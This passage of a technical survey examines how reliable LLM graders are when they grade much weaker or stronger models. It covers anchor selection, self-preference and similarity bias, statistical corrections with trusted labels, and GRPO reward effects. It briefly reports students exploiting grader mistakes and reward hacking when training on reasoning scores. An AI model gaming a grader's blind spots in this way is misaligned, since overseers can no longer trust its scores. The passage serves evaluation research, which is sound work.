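where θ is the ability of the model and β the difficulty of the question. It has the same shape as the Elo formula, with a question in place of an opponent. The resulting difficulties had a correlation of 0.13 with those for students on the USMLE and 0.39 on SAT mathematics. One reason for the low figure on the USMLE is that at least 90% of the models solved about three quarters of all its questions. When nearly every model solves two questions, the results can't show which of them is harder.

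Telling a model to act like a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point, and sometimes raised it. GPT-4o solved 95.2% of the USMLE questions normally and 96.0% when told to act like a weak student. Averaging a model's difficulty estimates over several such roles did help, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this to random errors cancelling out rather than to successful role-play. Their prompts barely described a weak student and included no examples of real students' mistakes. Adding these details might have worked better.

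The difficulty estimates were also weak predictors of which questions the models themselves would get wrong. When a model rated one question it later got wrong and one it got right, it rated the first as harder about 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5 did so 67% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about the models' confidence, because they were estimating difficulty for students and were shown the correct answer.

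All of these experiments used human students, so applying the results to weak AI models is an inference, and small models fail differently from people. Llama 2 7B, one of the weakest models in the study, answered 71% of the medical questions correctly but only 23% of the SAT mathematics questions. Strong models may be better or worse at predicting failures like these than at predicting students' mistakes.

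If a strong grader treats too much as obvious, it should tend to overlook what an answer leaves out. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this idea. Seven graders chose between a sound answer and one with a planted flaw. On 245 hard pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate overall than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (89.7% to 80.5%), but when the flaw was a missing qualification, Sonnet was right 59.2% of the time and Haiku 70.5%. The experiment doesn't show why. Sonnet may have filled in the missing qualification itself, or it may have given omissions less weight.

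### Comparing weak models with a strong anchor

In a pairwise evaluation, there is a second capability gap, between the anchor and the models being graded. Each model's score is the share of its comparisons with the anchor that it wins. If the anchor is much stronger than all the models, they lose nearly every comparison, and their scores bunch together near zero.

Suppose model A wins 1% of its comparisons and model B wins 2.2%. With 200 prompts per model, that is about two wins against four. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

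√(0.01 × 0.99/200 + 0.022 × 0.978/200) ≈ 0.0125.

The difference of 0.012 is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Against an anchor midway between them in ability, A would win about 40% of the time and B about 60%. B's odds of winning are a little over 2.2 times A's against either anchor, a lead of about 140 Elo points. But with the midway anchor, the difference is 0.2 and the standard error is about 0.049, so the difference is about four standard errors. To separate the models as clearly with the strong anchor, the developer would need about 3,600 prompts per model instead of 200.

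Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured the effect with 22 models on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of 750 challenging user requests and creative writing tasks. Each model served as the anchor in turn. Five graders also compared every pair of models on every prompt, about 866,000 comparisons in all, to produce a full ranking to check each anchor against.

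Anchor quality followed an inverted U, with mid-ranked models making the best anchors and the strongest and weakest models the worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as the grader, the best anchor was the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B. Using it gave a ranking that had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking, with 5 of the 231 model pairs in the wrong order. The worst anchor was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, with a correlation of 0.818 and 21 pairs in the wrong order. Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom of the ranking, did almost as badly at 0.827. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared the rankings with human votes.

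A strong anchor like o3 does badly because its answers beat those of every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts can't be used to tell which of the other models is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if they get different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share of any anchor. Detecting a small difference, where one model wins 55% of the informative prompts, takes 617 informative prompts. An evaluation would therefore need about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 and 1,010 with o3 Mini, both well above the benchmark's 750.

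Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise developers to avoid using an anchor where possible, for example when comparing three or fewer models. Otherwise, they recommend choosing a mid-ranked model as the anchor and reporting what share of its comparisons are informative. The 22 models they tested were all fairly capable, so a developer who compares early versions of a small model with a frontier model will probably lose more information than they found. A mid-ranked anchor for those early versions would be another small model.

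### Similar mistakes and higher scores

A grader may favour some models over others even with a well-chosen anchor, or with pointwise grading and no anchor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Nine graders marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without reference answers. The models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, which provided an independent measure of each model's accuracy and of how similar its choices were to the grader's.

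Two accurate models agree often just because both are right, so simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity. The researchers' measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities that the two models give to each option. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. On questions with k options,

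c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, roughly their accuracies. For example, a grader that is 70% accurate and a student that is 40% accurate would agree on 0.28 + 0.02, or 30%, of ten-option questions by chance. If they actually agree on 44%, κ is 0.14/0.70, or 0.2. A value of zero means that they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree.

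A weak model tends to have a low κ with a strong grader, even though κ adjusts for accuracy. Suppose the grader is right on 90% of questions and the student on 30%. They can both be right on at most 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer on at most 10%, so they agree on at most 40%. Chance agreement is about 28%, which limits κ to about 0.17, even if the student shares all the grader's mistakes. κ can reach 1 when two models are equally accurate.

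Accuracy therefore affects both the similarity and the score, so the raw correlation between the two, which averaged 0.84, proves little. Goel and colleagues used a partial correlation to remove the influence of the graded model's accuracy. The remaining correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant for all nine graders. It was generally weaker for the larger graders.

This bias can put models in the wrong order as well as shift their scores. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, though, Llama-3.1-70B was right more often, 51% of the time compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

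Goel and colleagues compare the effect to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation is that the grader often can't produce the right answer, and it is unlikely to reject a mistake it would have made too. Zhou and colleagues give examples that fit this explanation, in which graders solve a problem and compare results. The study by Goel and colleagues shows only a correlation. Proving that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to its grader without changing its ability, and nobody yet knows how to do that cleanly.

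How the gap affects a weak model's score depends on where the model comes from. If its mistakes have little in common with the grader's, it should score lower than an equally accurate model whose mistakes the grader shares. A small model may instead get an advantage if it comes from the grader's own family or was trained on the grader's outputs. Researchers call the advantage from training on the grader's outputs preference leakage.

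Using a second strong grader from another developer may help less than expected. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then measured how similar each model was to models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Two leading graders may therefore approve the same wrong answer even when different companies built them, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

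### When the grader compares an answer with its own

In some evaluations, a strong model chooses between a student's answer and its own, for example when the same model is both grader and anchor. Strong models pick their own answers more often than weak models do, but their answers are also better. To separate merit from bias, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual and coding questions whose answers a program could check. Eleven graders compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

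Most of the strong models' preference for their own answers was justified. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right 97% of the time. On the factual and coding questions, the best graders were right 81% to 89% of the time in such cases.

The results were very different when the grader's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer in 86% of such cases in mathematics and 73% on the factual questions. In both subjects, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own wrong answers, although they gave fewer of them.

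When the capability gap is large, the student is rarely right where the grader is wrong, so an average hides these cases. Suppose that on 100 questions either the grader or a weak student is right, but not both, with the grader right on 95 and the student on 5. If the grader chooses its own answer on 93 of the 95 questions it got right and on 4 of the 5 it got wrong, about 96% of its choices in its own favour are justified, but the student gets credit for at most one of its five correct answers.

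The 86% could reflect more than favouritism, because a grader that can't see an error may accept it whoever made it. Chen and colleagues did not compare how a grader treats its own mistakes with how it treats equally convincing mistakes by others. Jin and colleagues made this kind of adjustment with small models and medical images, and all six models still favoured their own errors. Favouritism and failure to see errors probably both contribute. Chen and colleagues also found that graders chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote longer reasoning before the verdict.

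## Correcting a grader's scores with trusted labels

A developer who knows how often a grader errs can correct its scores. Estimating that error rate requires trusted labels for some of the answers, which can come from people, software tests or an answer key.

If a model's true accuracy is p, the grader rightly accepts a share TPR × p of all its answers and wrongly accepts a share (1 − TNR)(1 − p). The observed pass rate s is the sum of the two:

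s = TPR × p + (1 − TNR)(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (s + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to LLM graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that raw pass rates are too high for weak models and too low for very strong ones. If the grader has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.68, the pass rate is too high for any model less than about 76% accurate.

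Those were the rates for the 30% accurate model in the earlier example, which had a pass rate of 49.4%. The correction gives (0.494 − 0.32)/0.58 = 0.30, the model's true accuracy. The 70% accurate model had a pass rate of 93.5%, with a TPR of 0.98 and a TNR of 0.17, so the correction gives (0.935 − 0.83)/0.15 = 0.70, also its true accuracy.

The divisor, TPR + TNR − 1, is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by it multiplies the sampling error in the pass rate by about 1.7 for the weak model and 6.7 for the strong one. With 1,000 graded answers, the standard error grows from 1.6 to 2.7 points for the weak model and from 0.8 to 5.2 points for the strong one.

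The error rates are themselves estimates, which adds more uncertainty. If the developer has n graded answers, plus trusted labels for m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

[s(1 − s)/n + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀] / (TPR + TNR − 1)².

With 200 labels from a random sample of each model's answers, the standard errors rise to about 5.8 and 12.3 points. But a developer who ignored the grader and averaged the 200 labels would get a standard error of only 3.2 points for either model.

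The Rogan-Gladen correction can therefore be worse than having no grader. Lee and colleagues worked out that when TPR and TNR are equal, the correction helps only if both are above about 85%, and they must be higher still when the model's accuracy is far from 50%. In a conference poster on the same work, they report that none of the graders they measured on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough to give the correction a clear advantage. People often disagree about which chatbot reply is better, so graders may do better on questions with definite answers.

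### Reusing labels for another model

The correction would save much more labour if labels for one model's answers could be reused for the next model. This works if the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct, because TPR and TNR are then the same for every model, even if the models differ in accuracy.

But Zhou and colleagues found that graders reject far fewer of a strong model's errors. In the example, correcting the strong model's score with the weak model's error rates gives (0.935 − 0.32)/0.58, or 106%, which is impossible.

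Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives a formula for this error. The grader accepts 8 points more of the strong model's correct answers than of the weak model's, and 51 points more of its wrong ones. Weighting these differences by the strong model's 70% correct and 30% wrong answers shows that they add 20.9 points to its pass rate. Dividing by the weak model's Youden's index of 0.58 gives an error of 36 points. The raw pass rates give a better comparison, putting the strong model 44 points ahead when the true gap is 40, while the reused correction puts it 76 points ahead.

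Changing the questions can cause the same problem. TPR falls as questions get harder, so labels from an easy test may not suit a hard one, even for the same model. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups of answers, such as short and long ones, if the grader treats them differently. Their experiments did not test reusing labels with real graders. On Chatbot Arena, they corrected each model's score with labels for that model, and their simulation of reuse kept the grader's error rates fixed.

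Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The graders saw each model's reasoning without its final answer, and the answer key supplied the trusted labels. Fiedler corrected both models' scores using labels for Qwen's answers only.

In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, placed Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The grader had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. As a result, the correction estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24%, when it was really 77%.

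Some of this difference may arise because the grader was prompted to judge whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient. The answer key only recorded whether the final answer was right, so rejecting a correct answer for thin reasoning could count as a grading error. That would still be a problem for reuse, because models differ in how fully they explain their answers.

Fiedler recommends measuring Youden's index for each model before sharing labels between them. Sharing is risky if the indices clearly differ, but it can also mislead when they don't. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, and the difference between their indices could have been due to chance. The reused correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

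Li ran a much larger test, covering 35 versions of a coding agent, each built on a different model or configuration, and 250 real software issues. Three graders read each issue and the agent's proposed fix, and the project's own tests supplied the trusted labels. The share of failed fixes that Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the graders, accepted ranged from 7.5% to 95% depending on the agent. All three graders accepted a larger share of failed fixes from more capable agents, even when Li compared agents on the same issues.

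Li then compared 20 pairs of older and newer versions, using labels for the older version to correct the newer version's score. In 59 of 60 cases, the corrected score gave a worse estimate of the difference between versions than the raw verdicts did. The average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, a factor of about five. In simulations where the graders' errors did not depend on the agent, reusing labels increased the error by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.7, so noise alone can't explain the result. With a fourth grader, Claude Opus 5.5, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the 87% of cases it completed.

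Software tests also make mistakes, and a fix that fails them might be more likely to be valid if it came from a stronger agent. To check this, Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of the fixes. It disputed the test result for 23% of the failed fixes that most graders had accepted, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. Adjusting for these disputes barely changed the link between capability and false acceptance.

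A grader's large lead in capability doesn't guarantee stable error rates either. Li also had GPT-6 Sol, a 2026 model, grade customer-service conversations by two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On retail tasks, GPT-4o's true success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude's, but GPT-6 Sol scored it 17.8 points higher. Under the service policy, agents were not allowed to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o did so much less often. The trusted labels didn't take the rule into account, but GPT-6 Sol cited it in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. The grader was applying a stricter standard than the one behind the labels, so its apparent error rate depended on how often each agent broke the rule.

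### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average score without estimating TPR and TNR. It starts with the pass rate on unlabelled answers and subtracts the amount by which the grader overestimates accuracy on labelled ones. For example, the grader accepts 49.4% of the weak model's unlabelled answers. If it accepts 99 of 200 labelled answers and only 60 are correct, it overestimates accuracy by 19.5 points, and the corrected score is 29.9%. PPI does not divide by a small number, which would magnify the sampling error.

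A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the verdicts count:

estimate = mean trusted label + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled answers − pass rate on labelled answers).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the average of the trusted labels. PPI++ uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor grader gets little weight. With 200 labels and unlimited grader verdicts, the standard errors in the example are about 2.7 points for the weak model and 3.1 for the strong one, compared with 3.2 from the labels alone.

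Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They treated a random tenth of the votes in each pairing, 41 to 49 votes, as trusted labels and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The Rogan-Gladen correction gave 90% confidence intervals 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which are nearly useless because a win rate can only range from 0 to 100%. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should.

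However, averaging the trusted votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide. The graders therefore barely narrowed the interval, as expected given their Youden's indices of 0.14 to 0.46. PPI++ mainly kept a poor grader from distorting the estimate.

PPI needs labels for each model it scores, even if the grader's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose the grader has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.68 on all models. A 70% accurate model then has a pass rate of 72.6%. The grader overestimates a 30% accurate model by 19.4 points, and subtracting that from 72.6% gives 53.2%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the correct 70%. Fiedler shows that PPI++ can share labels between models without bias only if λ is 1 divided by Youden's index, which makes it identical to the Rogan-Gladen correction. Developers therefore can't reuse labels across models without bias and also get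 the precision of PPI++.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many trusted labels a grader can save. Let ρ be the correlation between verdict and truth, with accepted and correct answers counted as 1 and the others as 0. In terms of the grader's error rates,

ρ² = p(1 − p)(TPR + TNR − 1)² / (s(1 − s)).

With unlimited verdicts, n trusted labels give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would without a grader. The verdicts account for a share ρ² of the variation in whether answers are correct, and grading more answers removes the uncertainty due to that share. Only more trusted labels can reduce the remaining uncertainty. A grader with a ρ² of 0.5 therefore at most halves the number of labels needed, however many answers it grades.

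Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method (one that is right on average) can save more labels. The proof assumes that the trusted labels come from a random sample, that each answer is scored right or wrong, and that the method uses only the grader's verdicts and the labels, not the content of the questions. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives a similar limit for ranking new models using old human votes. Adding more LLM comparisons can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few human ones.

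The main theorem applies when at least 50% of the grader's verdicts are right, but that share is no higher than the share of the model's answers that are right. In that case, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the grader can save at most half the labels.

For example, a model might get 990 of 1,000 answers right. A grader that is equally accurate makes 10 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers. In the best case, it rejects all 10 wrong answers and also 10 correct ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, ρ² is about 0.495, and the saving factor is 1.98. If it accepts 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 correct ones instead, the factor falls to about 1.3. If it accepts everything, it saves no labels.

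The saving is even smaller when the grader makes all of the model's mistakes and others of its own. On questions with two options, such a grader accepts every wrong answer if it marks answers by comparing them with its own. Dorner and colleagues show that the saving is then at most a factor of 1.125, for a grader that is right more than half the time.

The theorem leaves some ways to save more trusted labels. A grader that solves fewer problems than the model can still grade more accurately than the model if checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Developers can also split the questions into groups and use the grader mainly where it is strong. When Dorner and colleagues did this by subject, the factor rarely exceeded two for models of similar strength. A grader that reports a probability instead of a verdict gives more information, but they proved that the same limit applies to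 PPI if the calibrated probabilities are no more accurate than the model.

### How much a large lead saves

A grader with a large lead over the model can save much more than half the labels. If the grader's TPR and TNR are both 0.95 and the model is 30% accurate, the grader accepts 32% of the model's answers. ρ² is then 0.21 × 0.81/(0.32 × 0.68), or about 0.78, and the saving factor is about 4.6. The table shows how many trusted labels a developer needs for a standard error of one percentage point, assuming unlimited verdicts.

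| Model's accuracy | Grader's TPR / TNR | Saving factor | Labels without grader | Labels with grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.90 / 0.68 | 1.4 | 2,100 | 1,507 |
| 70% | 0.98 / 0.17 | 1.1 | 2,100 | 1,937 |
| 30% | 0.95 / 0.95 | 4.6 | 2,100 | 458 |
| 95% | 0.95 / 0.95 | 1.8 | 475 | 262 |

The last two rows describe the same grader. Once the model is as accurate as the grader, the factor drops below two, as the theorem requires. If the model is at least 50% accurate and the grader makes a fraction ε as many mistakes, the factor is at most 2/ε. For example, if the grader is wrong 5% of the time and the model is wrong 20% of the time, ε is 0.25 and the factor is at most 8. If the grader's TPR and TNR are equal, the factor is about 3.7.

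Experiments with real models found smaller savings. Dorner and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B grade answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by comparing each answer with their own. The savings factor exceeded two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model tested graded the weakest. The graders date from 2024 or earlier, and current models would make fewer mistakes on these tests.

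A grader usually saves fewer trusted labels when comparing two versions of a model than when scoring one. Both versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only the few tasks where they differ affect the comparison, and the grader's verdicts have to be right on those. In Li's study of coding agents, PPI++ with 80 labelled tasks narrowed the confidence interval for the difference between versions by only about 5%.

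A grader far more capable than the model it grades can therefore reduce the number of trusted labels needed several-fold, but the developer still needs labels for the model being scored. If that model is a student in training, its errors change as it improves, and old labels may no longer reflect how the grader scores those errors.

These methods also correct only averages. They can show that the weak model's true accuracy is 30% rather than 49%, but they can't identify which of the accepted answers are wrong. If the verdicts serve as rewards, a student still gets full reward for every wrong answer the grader accepts.

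## Training a weak model on a much stronger grader's scores

When a grader's verdicts serve as rewards, the effect of one verdict depends on the others in its group. Suppose a student writes eight answers to a prompt and the grader accepts one. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives an advantage A of +2.65 for the accepted answer and −0.38 for each rejected one.

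The algorithm then changes the student's weights to increase the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ) × A)

over all tokens, where A is the advantage of the token's answer, ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ within fixed limits. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set the limits at 0.8 and 1.3. A token in the accepted answer then gets no further push from this group once it is 30% more probable than before, and a token in a rejected answer gets none once it is 20% less probable.

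If the grader rejects all eight answers in a group, the student gets no signal. A student that succeeds 1% of the time gets at least one success in about 8% of its groups (1 − 0.99⁸). This rises to 34% at a success rate of 5%, and to 57% at 10%. A more capable grader can't raise these figures, because the rejected answers are wrong.

A weak student is also very vulnerable to the grader's mistakes, because most of its answers are wrong. Suppose it writes 10,000 answers, 100 of them correct, and the grader's TPR and TNR are both 95%. The grader accepts 95 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so 84% of the rewards go to wrong answers. Even with a TNR of 99%, just over half the rewards would. Zhou and colleagues measured a TNR of only 68% on a weak model's mathematics.

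Such mistakes create updates in groups that should produce none. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates that if a grader misjudges each of eight correct answers independently 5% of the time, its verdicts differ in 34% of such groups. When it rejects just one of the eight, that answer gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35. (The paper uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the population standard deviation.) When a grader accepts one of eight wrong answers, the signs are reversed.

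Random mistakes do much less harm to a student that is already fairly good. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which initially solved about 71.5% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. After training with about 15% of the verdicts flipped at random, the model solved 75.6%, compared with an average of 75.4% without flips. Yu ran the noisy version only once, and unlike random flips, a real grader's mistakes follow patterns that a student can learn to exploit.

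### Recovering a signal from failed answers

The simplest remedy is to sample more answers per prompt. With 64 answers instead of 8, the student that succeeds 1% of the time gets at least one success in 47% of its groups, but it needs 230 to reach 90%. Larger groups also don't make successes more common, so 6,400 answers contain about 64 successes however the developer groups them.

GRPO gives a rare success a lot of weight. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes prompts with success rates near 0 or 1 count for more. A lone success gets an advantage of 2.65 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64, compared with 1 for each success when half the answers succeed.

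Partial credit can give the student a training signal even when none of its eight answers is fully correct. For 5 + 2 × 3, a rubric could give one point for the order of operations and one for the total. If two answers multiply first but then add wrongly, and the other six earn nothing, those two get a reward of 0.5 and an advantage of +1.73, while the rest get 0 and −0.58. The student can then start learning the order of operations before it gets the total right. If 20% of its answers earn the order-of-operations point, 83% of its groups contain at least one that does. Token-level scores from a teacher provide even more detailed feedback, with a signal on every token of a wrong answer.

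On open-ended questions, the reward is often the weighted share of rubric criteria that the grader considers met. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such rewards fail to separate a student's answers. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs in a group that have identical rewards, and the uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all the rewards are identical. If six of a group's eight answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, a rate of 54%. The group still produces an update because its rewards are not all identical.

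The researchers trained two small students, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions. The grader was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored the students after training. Having the grader rate each criterion from 0 to 10, instead of marking it true or false, lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of student, grader and field, and the uniformity rate in seven.

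With gpt-oss-20b as the grader, students trained on ratings scored higher than those trained on true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, though most of the differences were small. With the weaker grader, they scored higher in only three of eight. The ratings from gpt-oss-20b were less accurate than its verdicts when checked against the majority view of three stronger models. A grader can therefore be more useful for training when it separates answers better, even if more of its individual judgments are wrong.

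Grading all criteria in one call is cheaper, but it made uniform groups more common in all eight combinations and lowered the students' scores in 10 of 16 comparisons.

Both students also scored higher on all four tests when trained with ratings from gpt-oss-20b, the stronger grader, than with ratings from Qwen2.5-3B. Some of that advantage may come from shared preferences, because gpt-oss-20b belongs to the same family as the model that scored the tests.

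A grader that gives nearly every answer the same score is of little use, however capable it is. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a score that is constant within a GRPO group adds nothing to the ranking of the group's answers. Mistral-Small 3.2 gives research proposals near-identical scores, so it would be a poor source of rewards for that task.

Groups whose answers all get the same score become common again as a student improves, because more groups are entirely correct. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training, while its accuracy levelled off. Scores for the reasoning can still separate one correct answer from another, but *PAPO* found that training on those scores alone led to reward hacking.

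### How rescaling magnifies small differences

Fractional scores bring a different danger, because tiny differences between them can produce large advantages. Suppose all eight answers are poor, and the grader gives seven of them 0.10 and one 0.12. The advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, the same as if one answer were correct and the rest wrong. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two answers per group, only the sign of the score difference affects the advantages. Scores of 0.31 and 0.30 then have the same effect as 0.9 and 0.1.

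Right-or-wrong rewards largely avoid this. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that in a group of eight with mixed results, their standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51. Fractional rewards have no such limit. The paper's example is a recommendation model whose reward depends on how many of 40 people named an item. In the worst case, a hit on an item that one person named gets the same advantage as a hit on an item that all 40 named. Training on such rewards broke down for one model but worked for another with an added control on length.

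An inconsistent grader makes the problem worse. If its scores for the same answer vary more than the model's answers differ in quality, chance largely decides which answer gets the highest reward. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the same condition for when a grader's noise distorts GRPO.

Yu measured how much damage magnified differences can do. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus a length penalty of at most 0.3. In a group of wrong answers, only the penalty differs, so the shortest answer gets the largest advantage. Over 40 training steps, the student's accuracy on GSM8K fell from about 71.5% to an average of 8% across four runs, and its answers shrank to a few tokens. When Yu discarded groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, accuracy rose to 75.4%. In a single run without dividing by the standard deviation, accuracy was 71.8%.

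Changing the maximum penalty to 0.1 or 0.5 did not prevent the collapse. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gives the reason. If every answer fails and answer i gets a small extra reward λsᵢ, then both the differences and the standard deviation are proportional to λ:

A = (λsᵢ − λs̄) / (λσ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ.

The λ cancels, so making the extra reward smaller changes nothing as long as it remains the main difference between the answers.

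Wang tested this with agents that did household tasks in a text-based simulation and got a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Over a tenfold range of λ, the agents predicted almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. They had settled into situations where nothing surprising happened. In all, eleven runs with both this reward and the division by the standard deviation collapsed, including some with other models and settings. Without the division, agents did about as well as agents with no extra reward.

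Whether training collapses depends partly on which wrong answers the small difference in score favours. When Yu rewarded the longest wrong answers instead of the shortest, accuracy stayed at about 74% in a single run, probably because a long wrong answer still contains an attempt at the problem. Weak students are most at risk because more of their groups contain no correct answer. A 7B model that solved 91% of GSM8K produced at most one such group in each batch of 32.

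Yu and Wang both used fixed rules to calculate the extra reward. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same magnification when a learned reward model gives nearly identical scores to a group of generated images. An LLM grader's slight preferences among a weak student's bad answers would presumably be magnified too, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on where the scores come from. To avoid this, developers can leave out the division or discard groups in which no answer meets a fixed standard, though discarding groups also loses any useful partial credit in them.

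### Grading during pretraining

A student in early pretraining is about as far behind its grader as a language model can be. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) developed Self-Improving Pretraining for this stage. They split a document into a context and the 128 tokens that follow it. The student writes several continuations of the context, called rollouts, and a stronger, fully trained model compares them in pairs. Each rollout's score is the share of comparisons it wins. They then use DPO to train the student to prefer the best rollout to the worst. DPO needs only a ranking, so the student can get a training signal even when all its rollouts are poor.

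The grader can also compare the rollouts with the document's real continuation, or with the stronger model's rewrite of it. This gives a student that can't yet write anything worth rewarding a good example to learn from. In runs that included these texts, the grader mostly chose them at first and chose the student's rollouts more often later.

Most of the experiments continued training a 1.4B Llama 2 model after ordinary pretraining. The table shows results with gpt-oss-120b as the grader. The quality win rate is the share of comparisons the student won against the original model. The standard tests cover general knowledge and reasoning, and the factuality scores come from separate runs in which the grader also checked facts.

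| Rollouts per context | Quality win rate | Standard tests | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary pretraining) | 49.0% | 46.8% | 44.0 |
| 2 | 69.9% | 49.4% | 46.2 |
| 4 | 75.5% | 49.9% | 48.8 |
| 8 | 84.3% | 51.1% | 56.9 |
| 16 | 86.3% | 50.8% | 57.6 |

Moving from 2 to 16 rollouts raised the win rate by 16 points and the factuality score by 11, and most of the gain came by the eighth rollout. A likely reason is that in a larger set, the best rollout is better and the worst is worse. If rollout quality followed a bell curve, the best of 2 would on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 would be 1.77 above it. The number of comparisons grows much faster, from 1 for 2 rollouts to 120 for 16. Using the real continuation as an anchor reduces the number of comparisons, but with eight rollouts it lowered the win rate from 84.3% to 72.1%.

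The win rates probably overstate the improvement. The same model, with the same prompt, graded the student in training and in the win-rate comparison, so the student may have learned some of the grader's preferences, including any bias towards a particular format. Scores on the standard tests, which have fixed answers, rose by only about four points.

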